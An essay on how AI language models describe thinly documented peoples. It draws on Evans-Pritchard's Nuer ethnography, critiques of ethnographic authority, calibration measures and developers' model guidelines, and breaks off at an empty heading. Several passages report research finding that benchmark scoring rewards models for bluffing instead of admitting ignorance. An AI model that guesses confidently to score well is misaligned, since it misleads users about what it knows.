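# How an AI model should speak about cultures it knows only from outsider sources

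## How outsiders came to speak for other peoples, and why this was questioned

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about almost any people, including many who have published little about themselves. The Nuer, for example, are a cattle-keeping people of about two million in South Sudan and western Ethiopia. If a user asks what the Nuer believe about twins, a model will probably reply that they believe twins are birds. This is a fair summary of a famous passage in anthropology, but the claim comes almost entirely from one Englishman who spent about a year among the Nuer in the 1930s, and the reply may well not mention him.

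An outsider source is an account of a people by someone who does not belong to it, and an insider source is an account by one of its members or institutions. A model that has learned about a people almost entirely from outsider sources could describe them plainly and state how sure it is, say whose account it is giving, or give priority to the community's own accounts. Anthropologists argued over a version of this problem long before chatbots existed, because they too had to decide who may describe a people and in what voice.

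### Twins, birds and a year in Nuerland

E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1902–1973), later professor of social anthropology at Oxford, wrote three books on the Nuer. Aranha, Freire and Menezes (2015), in *Nuer religion (obra)*, list one on livelihood and politics (1940), one on kinship and marriage (1951) and one on religion (1956), all based on fieldwork between 1930 and 1936. He published a paper on Nuer twins in 1936 and discussed them at length in the book on religion. The sociologist Stewart (2000), in *The comparative constitution of twinship*, quotes the central line: "a twin is not a person (ran), he is a bird (dit)".

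Evans-Pritchard explained that birds are children of God because they live in the air, and that twins are children of God because of the way they are born, so they too belong to the air. This explanation does not rest on multiple births, which birds share with many other animals. Accordingly, when infant twins died, people placed them in a tree so that they could fly away. When one twin of a pair died, there was no ceremony, since twins counted as a single social person and nobody could cut off half of that person from the living. In everyday life, everyone treated twins as two separate individuals. The sentence about birds belongs to a set of ideas about God, the air and death, and it sounds much stranger when quoted without them.

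Outsiders can err in either direction when deciding whether the Nuer meant literally that twins are birds. Sandor (1986), in *Metaphor and Belief*, argued that anthropologists too often explain a puzzling statement by calling it a metaphor. For example, the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest identified themselves with salmon. Outsiders who don't share the belief hear a figure of speech, but on Sandor's reading the Kwakiutl were saying nothing out of the ordinary. Sandor also accepted the anthropologist Roger Keesing's opposite warning, that scholars take other people's everyday metaphors literally and build exotic metaphysical systems out of them. Saying that the Nuer believe twins are birds therefore risks the mistake Keesing described, while saying that they compare twins to birds risks the one Sandor described. The word "believe" in the user's question is also doubtful, because Evans-Pritchard,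 in *The Concept of God in African Nuer Religion*, thought that the Nuer language had no word for "I believe". Evans-Pritchard was himself a convert to Catholicism, and he wrote in the preface to *Nuer Religion* that a writer's own faith, or lack of one, makes a great difference to how he describes somebody else's.

Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork among the Nuer went badly for a long time, and most of what is known about that comes from his own account in *The Nuer* (1940). The government of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan asked for the study and paid for most of it. Its forces had recently defeated the Nuer, who deeply resented the defeat. Evans-Pritchard had no interpreter and no adequate grammar, so he spent all of his first expedition and much of his second learning the language. He had begun to make friends at a lakeside camp called Muot dit when soldiers surrounded it at sunrise, searched for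 two prophets who had led a revolt, and took hostages. He left soon afterwards. The next year, on the Nyanding river, people refused his greetings and turned their backs. When he asked a man named Cuol for the name of his lineage, Cuol gave the name of his tribe instead, asked what Evans-Pritchard would do with the information, and finally demanded tobacco.

Evans-Pritchard spent three and a half months among the Nuer in 1930, five and a half in 1931, and seven weeks each in 1935 and 1936. He put the total at about a year and did not think that was enough. (Others give eleven months, and the note above an online reprint of his essay on God gives three years.) He never managed to train informants who could dictate texts to him, and worked by watching from the door of his tent and picking up scraps of talk. But once the Nuer accepted him, they filled his tent from early morning until late at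 night, and he felt he knew them more intimately than the Azande, whom he had studied for longer and could describe in more detail. He told readers about these conditions so that they could judge which of his statements were based on sound observation.

Later scholars have continued to use Evans-Pritchard's books and argue over them. In *Nuer Sociality and Current Kinship Controversy*, Shapiro (2019) argued that the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who relied heavily on Evans-Pritchard in an attack on sociobiology, had distorted the Nuer record. Sharon Hutchinson studied the Nuer directly and described in *Nuer Dilemmas* (1996) how money, war and the state had changed the life Evans-Pritchard saw. Nuer authors are much harder to find in this literature, but Wal Duany, a Nuer political scientist, for example, wrote a doctoral dissertation on Nuer political order in 1992.

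### The professional replaces the man on the spot

The historian of anthropology James Clifford examined why readers accepted a year of obstructed fieldwork as the basis for the standard account of a people, with *The Nuer* among his main examples. *On Ethnographic Authority* (Clifford, 1983) traced how university-trained fieldworkers acquired ethnographic authority, the standing a writer claims, and readers grant, to say what another people is like.

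In the late nineteenth century, anthropologists did not yet have the authority to speak for other peoples. Missionaries and colonial officials had often lived among a people for far longer than they had and spoke the language better. Theorists in Europe built general schemes from the reports these "men on the spot" sent them. The best of the reporters were modest about what they knew. R. H. Codrington, an evangelist who published *The Melanesians* in 1891 after long work with local translators, believed that real understanding began only after ten years or so.

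The roles of fieldworker and theorist then merged. A committee on the tribes of north-western Canada first employed E. F. Wilson, who had been a missionary among the Ojibwa for nineteen years, but soon replaced him with Franz Boas, a physicist who was becoming an anthropologist. In the 1920s Bronislaw Malinowski, who had camped among the Trobriand Islanders off New Guinea, established the fieldworker who was also a theorist as the model for the profession. He and his allies argued that missionaries, traders and officials lacked the right hypotheses and the necessary neutrality. When a colonial magistrate named Rentoul contradicted the scientific findings on what Trobrianders thought about paternity, the anthropologists' journal *Man* published a rebuke of his "police court perspective". Clifford uses the phrase "You are there, because I was there" to sum up the new claim that fieldworkers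 made to their readers.

The change was partly a gain. Missionaries wanted converts and magistrates wanted order, and a trained observer who wanted neither could notice things that both had missed. But the change also gave people with a year or two in the field more authority than people with twenty, and it needed justifying. Clifford found six innovations, which he called shortcuts, that served to justify it.

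1. The fieldworker became a public figure. Malinowski and Margaret Mead made the job look both scientific and heroic, and a prescribed cultural relativism set the professional apart from anyone who had come to convert or to govern.
2. Anthropologists tacitly agreed that they could "use" a language without mastering it. Mead defended this in 1939: a fieldworker needed enough to ask questions, keep up rapport and get results on a chosen subject. Robert Lowie, of an older school, replied that nobody would trust a translation of Proust by someone who knew French that well.
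3. Looking came to count for more than listening. If a culture consists of ceremonies, gestures and typical behaviour, a trained onlooker can record it, and need not rely on local experts, who have interests of their own.
4. Theory told the fieldworker what to collect. With W. H. R. Rivers's method of taking down genealogies, or A. R. Radcliffe-Brown's idea of social structure, one could gather kinship terms and skip much of the rest.
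5. A part stood for the whole. No one can take in an entire culture in eighteen months, so the ethnographer picked an institution, such as a ritual or a system of exchange, and read the society through it.
6. History dropped out. A short visit shows the cycle of one year, and the writer presented that cycle as how the people live.

The ethnographic present is the habit of describing a people in the present tense, whatever the date of the observation. It misleads most obviously when the text is old. In 1940 Evans-Pritchard estimated the Nuer at around 200,000. There are about ten times as many now, many of them are Christians, and they have been through decades of civil war. Yet in 2000 Stewart wrote that for the Nuer twins are birds, without dating the observation. A teaching page, University of Hawaii's *Unit 3*, also uses the present tense to say that the Nuer show no great sorrow at a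 death and refuse to eat birds or their eggs. A student could reasonably take either sentence as a description of the Nuer today.

*The Nuer* used nearly all the shortcuts, and Clifford thought it perhaps the tour de force of the style. Evans-Pritchard could converse effectively only towards the end of his stay, had few informants, and relied mostly on what he saw. He organised the book around a theory of how territorial groups and lineages divide and combine in a society without a government, and he said openly that facts can only be selected and arranged in the light of a theory. None of this makes him wrong. Clifford called the book "a kind of miracle", though he noted that each of the shortcuts has been disputed ever since. Later readers may miss Evans-Pritchard's warnings, because he put them in the introduction and people copy sentences from the chapters.

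### How talk became "the Nuer"

Clifford used an idea from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur to explain how a conversation in a cattle camp becomes a sentence in a book. Talk depends on who is speaking to whom, where and when, and one has to be there to follow it fully. A text can be read away from that setting. The ethnographer always leaves eventually and takes away notes, in which a remark one man made on a particular afternoon starts to become an example of something. By the time the book appears, the writer no longer needs to say who made the remark and can present it as evidence about a culture.

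But a statement with no speaker still seems to need an author, so the writer supplies one. In Clifford's account, this invented author has a name like "the Trobrianders", "the Balinese" or "the Nuer". Evans-Pritchard, for example, reported a bitter comment on the recent fighting, that the government had firearms while its victims had only spears. One man, or perhaps several, said this to him, no doubt in anger, but he wrote that "Nuer" had often remarked it. A few pages later, in the chapter on cattle, he wrote that all the Nuer tribes regard growing crops as a chore that poverty forces on them, without reporting any remark to that effect.

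Clifford analysed one paragraph of the book, about the *diel*, members of a tribe's leading clan, to show how smoothly this goes. Evans-Pritchard begins by saying that "aristocrats" is not quite the right translation, because the idea of one man lording it over others is repugnant to Nuer. In this note on vocabulary, he already attributes a settled attitude to a whole people. He then switches to "you", writing that if you are a *dil*, you are one of the owners of the country. He ends by comparing the village gathering round such a man to a herd gathering round a particular beast, an image from the Nuer world that he presents in his own voice. After a few sentences the reader can hardly tell who is speaking. The anthropologist Dan Sperber studied such sentences closely, and other writers have tried to avoid them by printing the dialogue itself.

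The Cuol episode has drawn later comment. Evans-Pritchard had written that the Nuer were expert at sabotaging an inquiry, and Jules-Rosette, in *Expression and Aesthetics in Science and Art*, used his work with them to discuss ethnography itself as "discursive sabotage". That description goes rather far, since an ethnographer who recorded every exchange without generalising would be of little use to anyone who wanted to know about the Nuer. Still, readers of the finished chapters cannot tell whether forty people volunteered a view or a single boy offered it while fishing.

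Readers also can't easily tell how many independent sources support a claim. In 1932 Charles and Brenda Seligman published *Pagan Tribes of the Nilotic Sudan*, a survey with a chapter on the Nuer. They had done no research among the Nuer and drew the chapter from Evans-Pritchard's notebooks. Anyone who found the same custom in that chapter and in his book *The Nuer* might wrongly think that two investigations had agreed.

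### The colonial critique

A harsher criticism concerns power rather than method or prose. Edward Said argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that European scholars, novelists and officials had built up a picture of an "Orient" that was passive, unchanging and unable to represent itself, and that this picture helped Europe rule the actual places. It could do so even if the individual statements were true, because one side did all the describing and each new author drew authority from earlier ones. Talal Asad, a former student of Evans-Pritchard, had already made a related criticism of anthropology in a collection he edited, *Anthropology and the Colonial Encounter* (1973). He did not treat anthropologists as mere agents of empire, but he argued that colonial rule had made the people they studied accessible and safe to live among, and that this one-sided relation shaped what anthropologists asked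 and what they left out.

The study of the Nuer is an uncomfortably good example of this. A government that had just defeated the Nuer commissioned the research, and the anthropologist wrote that he entered their camps "not only as a stranger but as an enemy". He kept his book short partly to make it more useful to administrators. Almost everyone he could cite on the Nuer was a traveller, soldier, official, missionary or linguist. Even the name "Nuer" probably comes from the neighbouring Dinka, while the people call themselves Nath.

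In *Writing Culture* (1986), a collection that Clifford edited with George Marcus, the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo wrote about *The Nuer*. Free (1991), in *The Politics and Philosophical Genealogy of Evans-Pritchard's The Nuer*, complained that Rosaldo had treated the book only as a product of colonial domination, while Clifford Geertz had traced Evans-Pritchard's work to the common rooms of Oxford and Cambridge. Free thought both had missed the politics in the work itself. The objection seems right, though limited. Knowing who paid for a study is a reason to look harder at some of its claims, here most obviously those about leaders, feuds and who could answer for whom, since a government would want to know those things. It is much harder to see what the Sudan administration could have gained from a report that twins are birds. The worries about that report are the ordinary ones about language,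 translation and how many people Evans-Pritchard asked.

In "Partial Truths", his introduction to *Writing Culture*, Clifford used "partial" in both senses. An ethnography is incomplete because no one sees a whole culture, and it is committed because the author writes from a particular position and for particular reasons. Realist critics thought this conceded too much, but Clifford did not claim that all accounts are equally good, and he admitted that the critics of colonial writing had not produced a systematic new method to replace the old ones. Geertz (1988) answered the same fear in *Works and Lives*. Explaining the trick of sawing a lady in half implies that she was never cut, but he argued that explaining how ethnographers persuade their readers does not imply that their work is fake. Evans-Pritchard did go to Nuerland and learn something about twins, but his account is an outsider's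 from the 1930s, and it should be labeled that way when someone passes it on.

### How the label comes off

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, split into short units called tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. This procedure doesn't require the model to identify who wrote a sentence, when, or on what evidence. The model can learn those things only if they appear in the text, close enough to the sentence to help with prediction, and for the Nuer twins they mostly do not. The soldiers and the missing interpreter are in one book, the birds are in another, and many retellings leave out both the date and the observer. *The Animistic Religion and Culture of the Nuer* (Bishop, 2020), a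 blog post, names Evans-Pritchard in places but describes twins as "believed to be special creation" without saying who believed this. Repetition adds to the problem, because ten pages based on one observer's notes can train a model much as ten independent accounts would. This does limited harm for the French or the Japanese, because the model also learns from the large amount they write about themselves. A thinly documented culture is one about which the training text contains little, and little of that by insiders. Its members may pass on most of what they know by speech, write in a language with few pages online, or have their books in libraries that no one has scanned, and developers' filters may then remove some of the text that does exist. Other cultures have less written about them than the Nuer, who have greatly interested anthropologists, but too little of the text about the Nuer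 is by insiders. A model is poorly placed to notice this gap, since the outsiders' sentences already have "the Nuer" as their subject.

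## The first view: describe plainly and state how sure you are

On the first view, a model asked about Nuer twins should state the best available account plainly and say how likely it is to be right. Evans-Pritchard wrote that when infant twins died, the Nuer placed them in trees, and people in the 1930s either did this or did not. The government that paid for his research and the soldiers who surrounded the camp at Muot dit may help explain what he asked and how people answered, but they don't change what his sentence means or what would make it false.

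Constant attribution can let a model avoid saying how sure it is. "Evans-Pritchard reported that twins are birds" is true whether or not any Nuer ever thought so, and a model could fill a page with such sentences without telling the reader anything about the Nuer. Constant attribution can also be condescending. If a model states French burial customs as facts but Nuer ones as an Englishman's reports, it treats Nuer customs as a matter of opinion, although there may be good evidence about both.

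### Emic and etic

The linguist Kenneth Pike, who trained missionaries to translate the Bible, coined the terms "etic" and "emic" in 1954 from "phonetic" and "phonemic", and anthropologists still use them when they argue about this. An etic description uses categories that an observer can apply to any language or people, while an emic description uses the distinctions that matter within a particular one. For example, English speakers pronounce the p in "pin" with a puff of breath and the p in "spin" without one. A phonetician records two sounds, but English speakers treat them as one because swapping them never changes a word, and most have never noticed the difference. In Hindi, the same difference separates *pal* (moment) from *phal* (fruit). Pike saw etic description as a starting point for discovering the emic system.

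Marvin Harris, an American anthropologist who looked for the causes of culture in material conditions, gave etic description a much larger role. For him, members of a culture are the final judges of an emic statement, because it concerns what they find meaningful or appropriate. Scientific observers judge an etic statement, which can be true even if no member would accept it. His best-known example comes from Kerala in southern India, where every farmer he interviewed insisted that he would never kill or starve one of his cattle. But their animals' histories showed that male calves died almost twice as often as females, and among cattle under a year old there were 67 males for every 100 females. The farmers knew that more males died and said that males were weaker. A few added that male calves got less time at the udder. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling males, which were of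 little use as draught animals in Kerala, without describing it to themselves that way. The ratio is good evidence that male calves died more often and weaker evidence for his explanation, but asking farmers about their beliefs would not have revealed the ratio or the explanation.

Both insiders and outsiders can make emic and etic claims. Evans-Pritchard, an outsider, made an etic claim when he estimated the Nuer population and an emic one when he wrote his sentence about twins. A Nuer demographer could also make etic claims about the Nuer. The distinction matters to the first view because the two kinds of claim need different checks. A census can correct a population estimate without asking people about their beliefs. The sentence about twins is also right or wrong, but most of the evidence that could settle it is in what Nuer people say and do about twins.

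### The replies to *Writing Culture*

Several anthropologists thought that Clifford and his colleagues had confused the question of who is speaking with the question of what is true. P. Steven Sangren, who had studied temple religion in Taiwan, published one of the earliest replies, *Rhetoric and the Authority of Ethnography* (1988). He argued that scholars' authority depends less on how ethnographers write than on the academic institutions that reward them, and that the critics were building their own authority in those institutions by exposing other people's. He also refused to treat a people's account of itself as final. In his work on Taiwan, he explained the power that worshippers attribute to their gods as a product of the worshippers' own social activity, an explanation few of them would offer.

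Roy D'Andrade, a cognitive anthropologist, made the point about truth more directly in *Moral Models in Anthropology* (1995). He defined an objective description as one about the thing described, and a subjective description as one about the describer's reaction to it. He accepted that researchers are biased but thought science works anyway, because its claims are definite enough for other people to prove or disprove, whatever anyone would like to be true. He wanted anthropologists to keep their moral models separate from their objective ones, and argued that any moral authority they had depended on getting the facts right.

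Scheper-Hughes (1995), in *The Primacy of the Ethical*, replied to him in the same issue of *Current Anthropology* and argued for a politically committed anthropology. She thought his split between ethical and scientific work rested on false assumptions about science, since scientific observation requires only that other observers can test or replicate a report. They disagreed about whether anthropologists should take sides, but both held that a report's standing depends on whether someone else can check it.

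Melford Spiro, in *Postmodernist Anthropology, Subjectivity, and Science* (1996), divided the case against a scientific anthropology into two arguments. The first is that human beings are too subjective to be studied scientifically or to conduct science objectively. The second is that objectivity is an illusion, and claiming it serves to keep women, ethnic minorities and third-world peoples down. Spiro rejected both. A researcher's hypothesis may well come from their culture and personality, but other people can still test it. He had done something like this in *Oedipus in the Trobriands* (1982), where he used Malinowski's field reports to dispute Malinowski's conclusion that the Trobrianders had no Oedipus complex.

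Annette Weiner's work is a clearer example. She began fieldwork in the Trobriands in 1971, saw women exchange great quantities of banana-leaf bundles and skirts after a death, and realised that Malinowski had largely overlooked a system of women's wealth. Weiner was also an outsider, and her correction was good because of what she saw. A Trobriander who disputed it would need evidence too.

Insiders can be wrong even about themselves. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (H. Russell Bernard, Peter Killworth and colleagues, 1984) reviewed research comparing people's reports of their own behaviour with records of it, and concluded that about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way. The finding concerns memory for behaviour, such as whom one talked to last week, and does not transfer easily to ideas about God and twins. Still, much ethnography consists of reports about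 who gives what to whom, and a patient outsider who keeps records may report this more accurately than a member who has never had a reason to count. The sociologist Robert Merton argued more generally that neither insiders nor outsiders have a monopoly on knowledge of a group.

These replies work well against anyone who thinks an outsider's account is worthless because of who wrote it, but they give much less reason to trust a particular account. D'Andrade, Spiro and even Scheper-Hughes relied on other people to test a claim, and for many peoples nobody has done so. Weiner restudied the Trobrianders and Hutchinson restudied the Nuer, but some peoples have had only one ethnographer. A model that describes them plainly therefore has to be careful in stating how sure it is.

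### What it means to be 90% sure

A speaker is well calibrated if about 70% of the things it asserts with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecaster. To pass a minimal test, the forecaster's average forecast must match the overall share of rainy days. The statistician Philip Dawid set a stricter test in 1982, which requires that it rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure.

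Researchers often summarise a model's failures on this test as its expected calibration error, or ECE. They put *n* questions to the model, record how confident it is in each answer, and sort the answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Then they calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share of them that are right, and conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is their average confidence. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more.

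Suppose a model answers 100 questions about Nuer customs with 90% confidence each time and gets 40 right. Its calibration error is 50 percentage points, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If it had given the same answers with 40% confidence, the error would have been zero, but the answers would have been no better. Calibration is therefore not enough. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

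A low overall calibration error can also hide a large error on one culture. Suppose the 100 Nuer answers belong to a test of 10,000 questions, all of which the model answers with 90% confidence. If it gets 8,960 of the other 9,900 right, it has 9,000 right answers in all, or exactly 90%. Its overall calibration error is then zero, despite the 50-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the Nuer questions. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is honest about thinly documented cultures has to calculate the error on those cultures separately.

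A speaker can also decline to answer, and the ECE formula has no term for that. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure this restraint separately from calibration. They describe epistemic honesty as asserting what one has grounds to assert, qualifying what is uncertain and withholding what one does not know. A model can often be right and still be dishonest in this sense. They measure restraint by how often a model abstains or hedges on questions it should not be able to answer. For calibration, they ask the model in a separate turn to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they count only the answers it gave without qualification. A model might do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might rarely admit ignorance but give low confidence ratings when asked, so a reader who never asks would see only the unqualified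 answer.

### Why a model guesses

To meet this standard, a model would have to admit fairly often that it did not know something about the Nuer. Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage such admissions. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the trouble starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A model that has learned what statements about birthdays look like will also produce them for people whose birthdays it has rarely or never seen, and it can't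 infer the right date from other text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new from the share of items seen only once.

Much of an ethnography is of this kind, including the names of lineages, villages and prophets. A model will probably invent some of these names if a user presses it for them. The sentence about twins is different, because so many pages repeat it that a model can easily reproduce it. But the theorem doesn't show that the sentence is true, because Kalai and colleagues assumed in their proof that the training text contained no errors.

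Their argument about the later stages, in which developers adjust a model to give better answers, is simpler. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that is partly made up. Developers who select and adjust their models to do well on such tests therefore reward bluffing.

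To fix this, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The model that got 40 of its 100 Nuer answers right would score 40 on an ordinary test but 40 − (9 × 60) = −500 on this one. A model that said "I don't know" every time would score higher, with zero. They wanted the main benchmarks to include penalties of this kind, because a few tests of honesty cannot outweigh many others that reward guessing.

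The argument shows clearly that the incentive exists, but it cannot show how much of any model's guessing results from it. Kalai and colleagues reprinted OpenAI's results for GPT-4, an older model, as evidence that later training can do damage. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for preferred answers. Something in the later training caused this, but the comparison does not show whether it was the scoring of benchmarks.

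### What the laboratories ask of their models

Two of the leading developers have published rules that come close to the first view. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Anthropic uses the text in training and gives it final authority over its other guidance, but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the kinds of honesty it requires. He also quotes Anthropic's reason for being strict, which is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them about the world as AIs become more capable and influential. In a passage on pluralism in the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. These general aims don't settle whether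 an answer about Nuer twins should mention Evans-Pritchard.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that the company reorganised the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Such norms can help a model that is helping someone write a letter of condolence to a family from another culture, but they are less useful for deciding how to describe that culture's funerals to a third party.

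OpenAI (2025) gave more direct advice about description in a version published a year earlier. It said that when models present "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions, they should provide proper cultural context, represent the group with respect, and be forthright about their knowledge and confidence. In one worked example, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The approved answer explains that it is a council of elders that settles disputes under customary law, that many communities value it, and that some of its rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer adds that modern courts should probably replace it.

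Both answers are in the present tense, and neither gives a source, a date or a degree of confidence. A model can learn from the example to withhold its verdict on a custom, but not to state how much it knows about the custom. This omission may be harmless for the jirga, since Afghans and Pakistanis have written a good deal about it, but an answer in the same form about Nuer twins would hide a much thinner record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the 2026 revision similar in philosophy and practice to the text it replaced, so the example is probably still a fair guide to the kind of answer OpenAI wants.

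### Sure about the book, or sure about the people

The main objection to the first view is that a model can be perfectly calibrated about the wrong claim. It could rightly be almost certain that Evans-Pritchard's books describe Nuer twins as birds, which anyone can check. It ought to be less certain that the Nuer themselves regarded twins as birds, but in an ordinary answer it will assert this in words it learned from the books.

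A model's calibration against the standard ethnography can differ widely from its calibration against the truth. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the customs of a small society, with 95% confidence each time. If 95 of its answers agree with the standard ethnography, its calibration error is zero. Later, elders and new fieldworkers check the same answers against much better evidence and find that only 60 were true of the society at the time. The calibration error is now 0.35.

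In practice examiners nearly always run the first test, because the ethnography is what they have. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend would not help here and could do harm. If the answer key comes from a book that is wrong, a model that correctly doubts the book loses nine points for saying so. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", that models repeat errors from their training text, and they note that later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That is possible because somebody already knows these are misconceptions, but nobody has compiled a list of the errors in what is written about most thinly documented cultures. And when other writers copy the original ethnographer, as the Seligmans did with Evans-Pritchard's notebooks, a model has more reason to be sure of what the record contains, but not of whether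 it describes the people correctly.

A defender of the first view can accept all of this. The reader asked about the Nuer, so the model should state how sure it is about the Nuer, treating the book's contents only as evidence. Suppose a model is 98% sure that an ethnography contains a claim, and such claims by such observers are true about 70% of the time. Then it should be roughly 0.98 × 0.70, or 69%, sure that the claim is true of the people, plus a little for the chance that the claim is true but not in the book. The mistake in the objector's example was to report the 98%.

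This is a good reply, and it uses the history of Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork as evidence of how far to trust his claims. He learned the language late, had few informants and met hostility at first, which all count against his claims. His later closeness to the Nuer supports them, as does the fit between the saying about birds and what he reported about funerals. A Nuer woman's testimony about twins would also count for a great deal, because she is in a position to know. Her testimony about the number of cattle in the district would get less special weight, because anybody could count them carefully.

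The 70% is the weak point, because no one has a large collection of ethnographic claims that have been independently found true or false. Scholars have restudied only a few peoples, often because they suspected a mistake or a change. So a model's confidence about a people is a rough judgement, and nobody can calculate a reliable calibration error for it. The problem is less serious for etic claims, some of which can be checked against a census or an old photograph, than for emic ones like the sentence about twins. It also gets worse with time, because evidence of what people thought in 1936 is weaker evidence of what their great-grandchildren think now. A precise percentage would therefore be overconfident, and words such as "probably" are more honest, provided the model applies them to claims about the people and not to claims about what the book says.

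A model that followed the first view would answer a question about what the Nuer believe about twins roughly like this: "In the 1930s the Nuer spoke of twins as birds, because they associated both with God and the air, and in daily life they treated twins as two ordinary individuals. It is very likely that people spoke this way and fairly likely that the explanation is right, but it is unclear how literally they meant it or how widely they shared the idea. Many Nuer are now Christians, and I don't know how many still hold it." The answer leaves out Evans-Pritchard because "very likely" and "fairly likely" already reflect everything that his circumstances reveal about his reliability. A reader who would have judged his reliability differently cannot tell that the whole answer depends on him.

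## The second view: say whose account it is

On the second view, readers should judge Evans-Pritchard for themselves, so a model should name him and say when and in what circumstances he was among the Nuer before reporting what he wrote about twins. This is attribution of perspective, which means saying who made a claim, when, and from what position. It requires more than a surname but less than an academic reference, since readers don't need the page number.

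### Who says that sacrifice is a bargain?

The best argument for this view starts from ethnographers' odd habit of making claims without showing whose they are. In *L'Interprétation en anthropologie*, Sperber (1981) took his examples from Evans-Pritchard's book on Nuer religion, which he chose because it was excellent and fairly open about its method. It includes the sentence "Through the sacrifice man makes a kind of bargain with his God." Sperber asked who was asserting this. Evans-Pritchard presumably was not, since ethnographers don't usually believe in the religions they study. He wasn't quoting a Nuer either, or he would have said so. Sperber concluded that the sentence was a compromise between what the Nuer thought and the words Evans-Pritchard had to express it.

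Novelists write sentences of this kind all the time. In "Peter walked to the window. It was raining now", the second sentence gives Peter's impression of the weather, though it looks like a plain report. If Peter is hallucinating, the street may be dry. A novelist can leave this open without harm. In an ethnography, though, readers can take the sentence about sacrifice in three ways, each of which needs different evidence: as a translation of what a Nuer might say, as something the Nuer would accept if they heard it, or as an assumption that helped Evans-Pritchard predict what the Nuer would do.

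Sperber said that phrases like "it is said that" have no specified speaker. Clifford extended the point to "The Nuer think ...", which appears to name a speaker but mixes the ethnographer's claims with those of one or more informants, in proportions nobody can recover. Sperber's remedy, which he developed in English in *On Anthropological Knowledge*, was to add a "descriptive comment", a note on what an interpretation represents and how. It works like the legend of a map, which lets a reader infer from a dark patch on the right that there is a forest in the east. Sperber wanted ethnographers to keep interpreting, because he thought a bare record of observations would be tedious and less helpful to readers. But he thought nobody could use an interpretation as scientific evidence without a descriptive comment.

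A model might write, "The Nuer think of sacrifice as a bargain with God." Attributing each claim in that sentence to whoever made it takes four steps.

1. Name the writer and the date. "Evans-Pritchard, who worked among the Nuer in the 1930s, described one kind of Nuer sacrifice as a ransom and a kind of bargain with God." A reader may still suppose that the Nuer themselves talked of bargains.
2. Say who chose the words. "'God' is his translation of *kwoth*, which he also translated as 'Spirit', and 'ransom' is his translation of *kuk*, which also covered buying and selling." Sperber thought that "ransom" had unsuitable Christian overtones.
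3. Find the people who spoke. "He heard one man, whose relatives thought he was killing too many cattle, answer that he had ransomed their lives."
4. Mark the inference. "He concluded from this and other evidence that the Nuer in general saw such sacrifices this way." Evans-Pritchard was more cautious than most people who repeat him, and wrote only that the sacrifice "appears to be regarded" as a ransom.

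The third step changes the meaning most, because "the Nuer think" leaves out the quarrel in which the man was speaking. His relatives suspected that he sacrificed so often because he loved meat. He defended himself by listing the serious illnesses in the family and describing the ox he had killed for each. Sperber pointed out that he may have been quoting a traditional formula rather than explaining his own idea of sacrifice, so that his critics would have to either attack tradition or leave him alone.

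The four sentences total more than eighty words, while the original had ten. A model that treated every sentence this way would exhaust its readers. But the first step adds only a few words, and a model can keep the other steps for claims that are strange, disputed or important to the person asking.

### Dialogue and polyphony

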